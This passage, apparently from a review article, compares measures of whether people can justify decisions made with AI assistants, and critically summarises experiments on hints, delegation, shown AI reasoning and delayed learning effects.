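Each of these measures has a use, and a justification test can't replace all the others.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether people like the tool and may want to use it again | Empty explanations, wrong decisions and missing reasons | A few rating questions |
| Felt understanding | Gaps in people's knowledge that they are aware of | Gaps they haven't noticed | A few rating questions, preferably before and after a test |
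| Accuracy | Whether decisions are right | Right decisions that people can't explain or explain wrongly | Cases with known answers |
| Appropriate reliance | Whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice | Why they followed or rejected it | Cases with known answers, enough AI errors and often a decision before the advice |
| Justification test | Whether people can give reasons, compare alternatives and find errors | Whether the decision was right, and whether the stated reasons were the real ones | Time without the AI, carefully written questions, a rubric and scorers |

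Satisfaction ratings are enough for a company that wants to know whether its employees are willing to use an assistant. They may also help it choose between two versions if it already knows people can justify their decisions equally well with both. They are a poor way to choose between explanations, because people can be just as happy with an empty one.

Users' reports of how well they understand their decisions are more useful as a warning than as reassurance. Balepur and colleagues' students preferred the coding agent but recognised that they understood their code less well, and their test results were consistent with this. If many users say they couldn't explain their decisions, a company has good reason to investigate without waiting for a formal test, but it learns much less if they all say they could.

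Accuracy is enough when nobody needs the reasons and mistakes are quickly noticed and do little harm, as with boxes that the company can easily return. An official who has to explain a refusal to an applicant also needs to know the reasons for it, however often the software is right.

Appropriate reliance is the better measure for people whose only job is to block bad AI output. If a moderator reliably rejects unsafe answers and someone else handles complaints, it may not matter much whether the moderator can explain each rejection. But researchers need to test the moderator on the kinds of errors that will occur in practice. A moderator who rejects bad answers because of their awkward style may start accepting them once the AI writes better.

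A company that needs to know whether users can justify their decisions can test a random sample of them. For example, it could record accuracy for all 1,000 users of an assistant and give a justification test to 100 chosen at random. If half of those 100 can explain why the main alternative was worse, the share among all users is probably between about 40% and 60%. The sample has to be random because users who volunteer to explain their decisions are likely to be more able to do so than the others.

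## What the tests show about different forms of assistance

What people can do without an AI after using it seems to depend partly on how it helped them. The same language model can answer a question outright, give hints, comment on what the user has written or show how it reached its answer. A company whose employees can't justify decisions they made with an assistant may therefore not have to take it away, and could change how it helps them instead.

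The clearest evidence comes from a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews. About a thousand high-school students practised maths with GPT-4, with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Compared with the students who had no AI, those with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Those with the hints did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. This suggests that much of the damage came from giving students the answers, though it doesn't prove that the hints were harmless.

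Fan distinguishes the form of assistance people get from how much of the thinking they do themselves. For example, a student can click through hints without thinking, or check a finished answer line by line. Fan found three experiments that randomly assigned the form of assistance and none that randomly assigned the amount of thinking. Advice about how to use an AI therefore rests on weaker evidence than advice about how to design one.

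### Delegating the work or asking for explanations

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) looked at both. They asked 52 programmers to write two short programs with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as printing the passing seconds while other functions run. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. Half, chosen at random, also had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked.

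Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the researchers had told people about the quiz but encouraged them to work as fast as possible. Anthropic gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. This was 0.74 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

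The groups differed most on the debugging questions, in which people had to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors of their own (a median of three, compared with one) and had to fix them. That is plausible, but the researchers had not planned to compare types of question, and they did not vary how many errors people encountered. The debugging questions closely resemble the error-finding part of a justification test, but the quiz covered Trio in general, and people never had to explain why they had written their own programs as they had or what else they could have done.

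Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
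| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These results don't establish that people should ask for explanations. As in the fraction experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so, as Anthropic says, this part of the study doesn't show that their choices caused their scores. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Even if we take the scores at face value, the seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the average programmer without AI, so asking for explanations may have prevented a loss without producing a gain.

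Slowing people down may not be enough. Participants who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, though each group had only nine people.

Another experiment in Fan's review found that AI access can help. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 people supervised tests, and those who had been able to use an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after losing access than those who had never had it. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they had to work alone. The comparison between these two groups has the same weakness as the one in Shen and Tamkin's study. That weakness doesn't affect the overall gain, which shows that access to an AI need not reduce what people can do without it.

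The evidence that delegation itself does harm is better, because Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned students to a coding agent or a restricted chatbot, and those who used the agent understood their own code less well. Researchers could test explanations the same way, by randomly giving people an assistant that only explains or one that only writes code.

### Recommending an option or commenting on the user's reasons

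An assistant can also wait for the user to make a choice and explain it before offering any reasons of its own. The employee might write, "I'd order from B, because it's the cheapest that can deliver in time," and the assistant might then suggest checking whether B's price includes shipping.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant that recommends investments with one that comments on the user's own reasoning. The study asked 21 people, most of them experienced investors, to choose from 31 investment funds for a cautious 40-year-old who wanted a diversified portfolio. They first built a portfolio without AI, then revised it twice, once with each assistant. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI had people write down their plan and their reasons, then inserted comments into their text. The researchers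 had instructed ExtendAI not to recommend particular funds, though it occasionally mentioned some as alternatives.

Eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI, even though the task took about twice as long with ExtendAI (17.5 minutes compared with 8.6). Some liked that RecommendAI gave them suggestions they could act on at once, and found it annoying to type out their reasoning for ExtendAI. Others felt that RecommendAI left them out of the decision, and one admitted following it "without thinking too much about it".

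Before the 21 participants saw how their investments had performed, 18 felt confident in their decisions with RecommendAI and 14 in their decisions with ExtendAI. Afterwards, nine were satisfied with their RecommendAI decisions and 14 with their ExtendAI decisions. Reicherts and colleagues take this as a sign that people understood the risks better with ExtendAI. But satisfaction also depended on invented price movements, and the researchers themselves suggest that people may have blamed RecommendAI for bad results.

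The claim that ExtendAI led to better decisions is even weaker. People added an average of 3.0 countries to their portfolios with ExtendAI and 2.3 with RecommendAI, but this difference is small compared with the variation between individuals (standard deviations of 5.9 and 4.2). The balance between industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. With so few people, the researchers sensibly reported no significance tests.

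People using ExtendAI wrote down their plans and reasons, which is the kind of text a justification test would score. Reicherts and colleagues used this text to measure how much people changed their plans, and found that 23% of final trades differed from what people had written. They could not compare the quality of people's reasons between the two assistants, because nobody wrote any with RecommendAI. They also didn't question people later without the AI, though it would have been simple to ask everyone to defend their finished portfolio with both assistants closed.

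Thinking a decision through before getting an assistant's input can also make people stubborn. Participants who were still making up their minds said they got more out of ExtendAI's comments than those who had already worked out a full plan. One participant with a full plan said that "you just want to believe in your belief". This fits Tetlock and colleagues' finding that people who have taken a position mostly look for reasons why it was right. An assistant that comments on people's reasoning should probably do so early.

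The best evidence that AI comments on users' explanations help comes from the experiments with trainee teachers described in the previous section. When they later worked without AI, trainees who had received these comments justified new diagnoses better than those who had received an expert's solution. The experiments did not compare the comments with an AI's recommendation.

### Showing the AI's reasoning

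Many assistants now show the steps they took before answering. An employee who reads how the assistant compared three suppliers can repeat more reasons to a manager, and could notice that a step left out shipping. But in two large experiments, seeing the reasoning made people trust the AI more without helping them use its advice better.

In the first, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people answer ten logic questions of the kind used in law school admissions. The researchers had picked questions on which the AI was right only half the time. They randomly assigned people to one of three displays:

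| What people saw | Correct answers (of 10) | How many they thought they had right | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| A summary of the reasoning, with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| The full reasoning, with the answer behind a button | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the first two displays is the most reliable because both used GPT-5. The summary raised trust but not accuracy. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from about 0.4 fewer correct answers to 0.2 more, so any benefit must have been small.

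People who saw the full reasoning did clearly worse. But GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so this group used another model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models got the same number of questions right, but one may have reasoned less clearly or made more misleading mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would do worse with a longer version of the same reasoning. In their comments, 35% of this group described mostly taking the AI's answers, while 21% said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's.

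All three groups overestimated their scores by about two questions. Participants who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI overestimated slightly more than the others, which is another reason not to rely on people's own accounts of how carefully they work.

The second experiment tested what happens when people know something the AI doesn't. The employee might remember that B's last delivery arrived damaged, which isn't in any of the quotes. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) recreated this situation with 752 people acting as hiring managers. Participants saw ratings of each candidate's education and experience, decided whether to hire, read the AI's recommendation and decided again. After the first 20 candidates, they also saw a rating of how well each candidate's personality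 fitted the job. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

The researchers randomly assigned people to see none of the AI's reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one:

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, without the personality rating | Agreed with the AI, with the rating | Gain in accuracy with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
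| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Everyone made much better decisions with the extra rating, but those who had seen the AI's reasoning improved less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. The figures on agreement support this, since people who saw the reasoning deferred more to an AI they knew was missing the most important fact. The smaller gains in accuracy are weaker evidence. Seeing the reasoning had already modestly improved people's decisions on the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good idea, so they had less room to improve. The effect is also small, at two or three decisions in a hundred.

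Neither experiment asked people for their reasons or tested them after taking the AI away, which makes the hiring results in particular harder to interpret. A manager who rejected a candidate with an excellent personality rating may have forgotten the rating while reading the AI's argument, or may have considered it and decided that poor experience mattered more. The decision is the same either way, but the manager could justify it only in the second case. The researchers could have distinguished the two cases by hiding the AI's reasoning and asking, "What counted in this candidate's favour?"

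### Making users do part of the work

Tao and colleagues found that students who had to give a reason for each choice accepted fewer of an AI's flawed suggestions. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested three other ways to make people think. They randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates in Europe to an ordinary chatbot or to one of these versions:

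- The first asked people to explain its answers in their own words, then corrected misunderstandings.
- The second confronted them with counterarguments and plausible wrong answers.
- The third nudged them towards the next step, and gave a solution only after they had tried.

Everyone used their chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about coins on a balance scale. After each task, they answered an open question, which a researcher marked with a prepared scheme. All three versions led to higher average marks than the ordinary chatbot, by these numbers of standard deviations:

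| Version | Concept | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Own words | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Counterarguments | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Hints | 0.56 | 1.14 |

Only the effect of hints on the puzzle was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.002). The other differences are encouraging, but with about 21 people per group they could be due to chance.

It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The ordinary chatbot gave one long answer, while the other versions kept their replies short and offered quizzes and summaries. People seldom pressed the buttons for a hint or a solution, so if the hints version helped, it probably did so by steering the conversation back to the next step. People with the counterarguments version saw about 2.5 of its questions per task and answered fewer than one, which limits how much the questions could have helped.

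The open questions resemble the part of a justification test where people give reasons, but the researchers didn't ask people to defend a decision, compare alternatives or find errors. They also don't say whether they closed the chat before people answered. Because everyone had some form of AI, the experiment can't show whether hints preserved everything people would have learned alone or only reduced the loss.

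Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5 but averaged 1.90 out of 3 on the question about it. Those who had to use their own words rated themselves slightly lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, averaging 2.36. Trying to explain the concept may have shown them what they didn't know about it.

### Whether the benefit lasts

The fact-checking experiment by Churina and colleagues was a harder test of making users work, because it included a follow-up ten days later without the AI. Some participants received a verdict on each claim from the AI system Althea, with its sources. Others got no verdict and instead chose what to examine, such as the reliability of a source or the best arguments on each side, before reaching their own conclusion. A third group read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group, who checked the claims with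 whatever websites and tools they liked.

| Group | Correct straight after | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict from Althea | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided by Althea, no verdict | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | – | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

Withholding the verdict made no detectable difference at any point. On the new claims, the 95% interval for the guided group runs from about 10 points worse than the verdict group to 6 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. The result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that people will learn to check claims if an AI walks them through the evidence. Althea still found and organised the evidence for both groups, and those may be the skills that people need to practise.

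Both groups that used Althea still did eight or nine points better on the claims they had checked than people who had read unrelated news, so they remembered a little about those claims. On new claims, they did about as well as the news readers. Using Althea therefore mostly failed to improve people's ability to judge claims, but the experiment gives little sign that it harmed that ability.

The advantage of the people who searched for themselves is much less secure, because the researchers did not recruit this group at the same time as the others or assign people to it at random. Only 46% came back for the follow-up, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who returned may have been unusually keen or skilled. If those who dropped out had returned and scored 61%, like the news readers, the group's average would have been about 69%, and more than half of its advantage would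 disappear. Members of this group may also have searched for answers during the follow-up, since they took it online and had searched the first time.

Participants in the follow-up quiz marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking evidence and rated their confidence, but they did not have to give reasons for their answers. The quiz therefore could not show whether withholding the verdict helps people justify their conclusions. Asking for one piece of evidence per claim would have been enough to test this.

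Other delayed tests have produced mixed results. Churina and colleagues cite a study by Rani and colleagues in which an AI that discussed the news persuasively made people more accurate at first, but worse at recognising fake stories without help after four weeks. Fan describes a 120-person experiment by Barcaui in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who had studied in the traditional way. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, however, people still benefited from the assistant after a week.

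The form of assistance could explain some of this disagreement, but the studies also differ in subject, participants and length of delay, so comparing their results can't separate these causes. To do that, researchers would have to give people different forms of assistance with the same decision and question all of them after the same delay.
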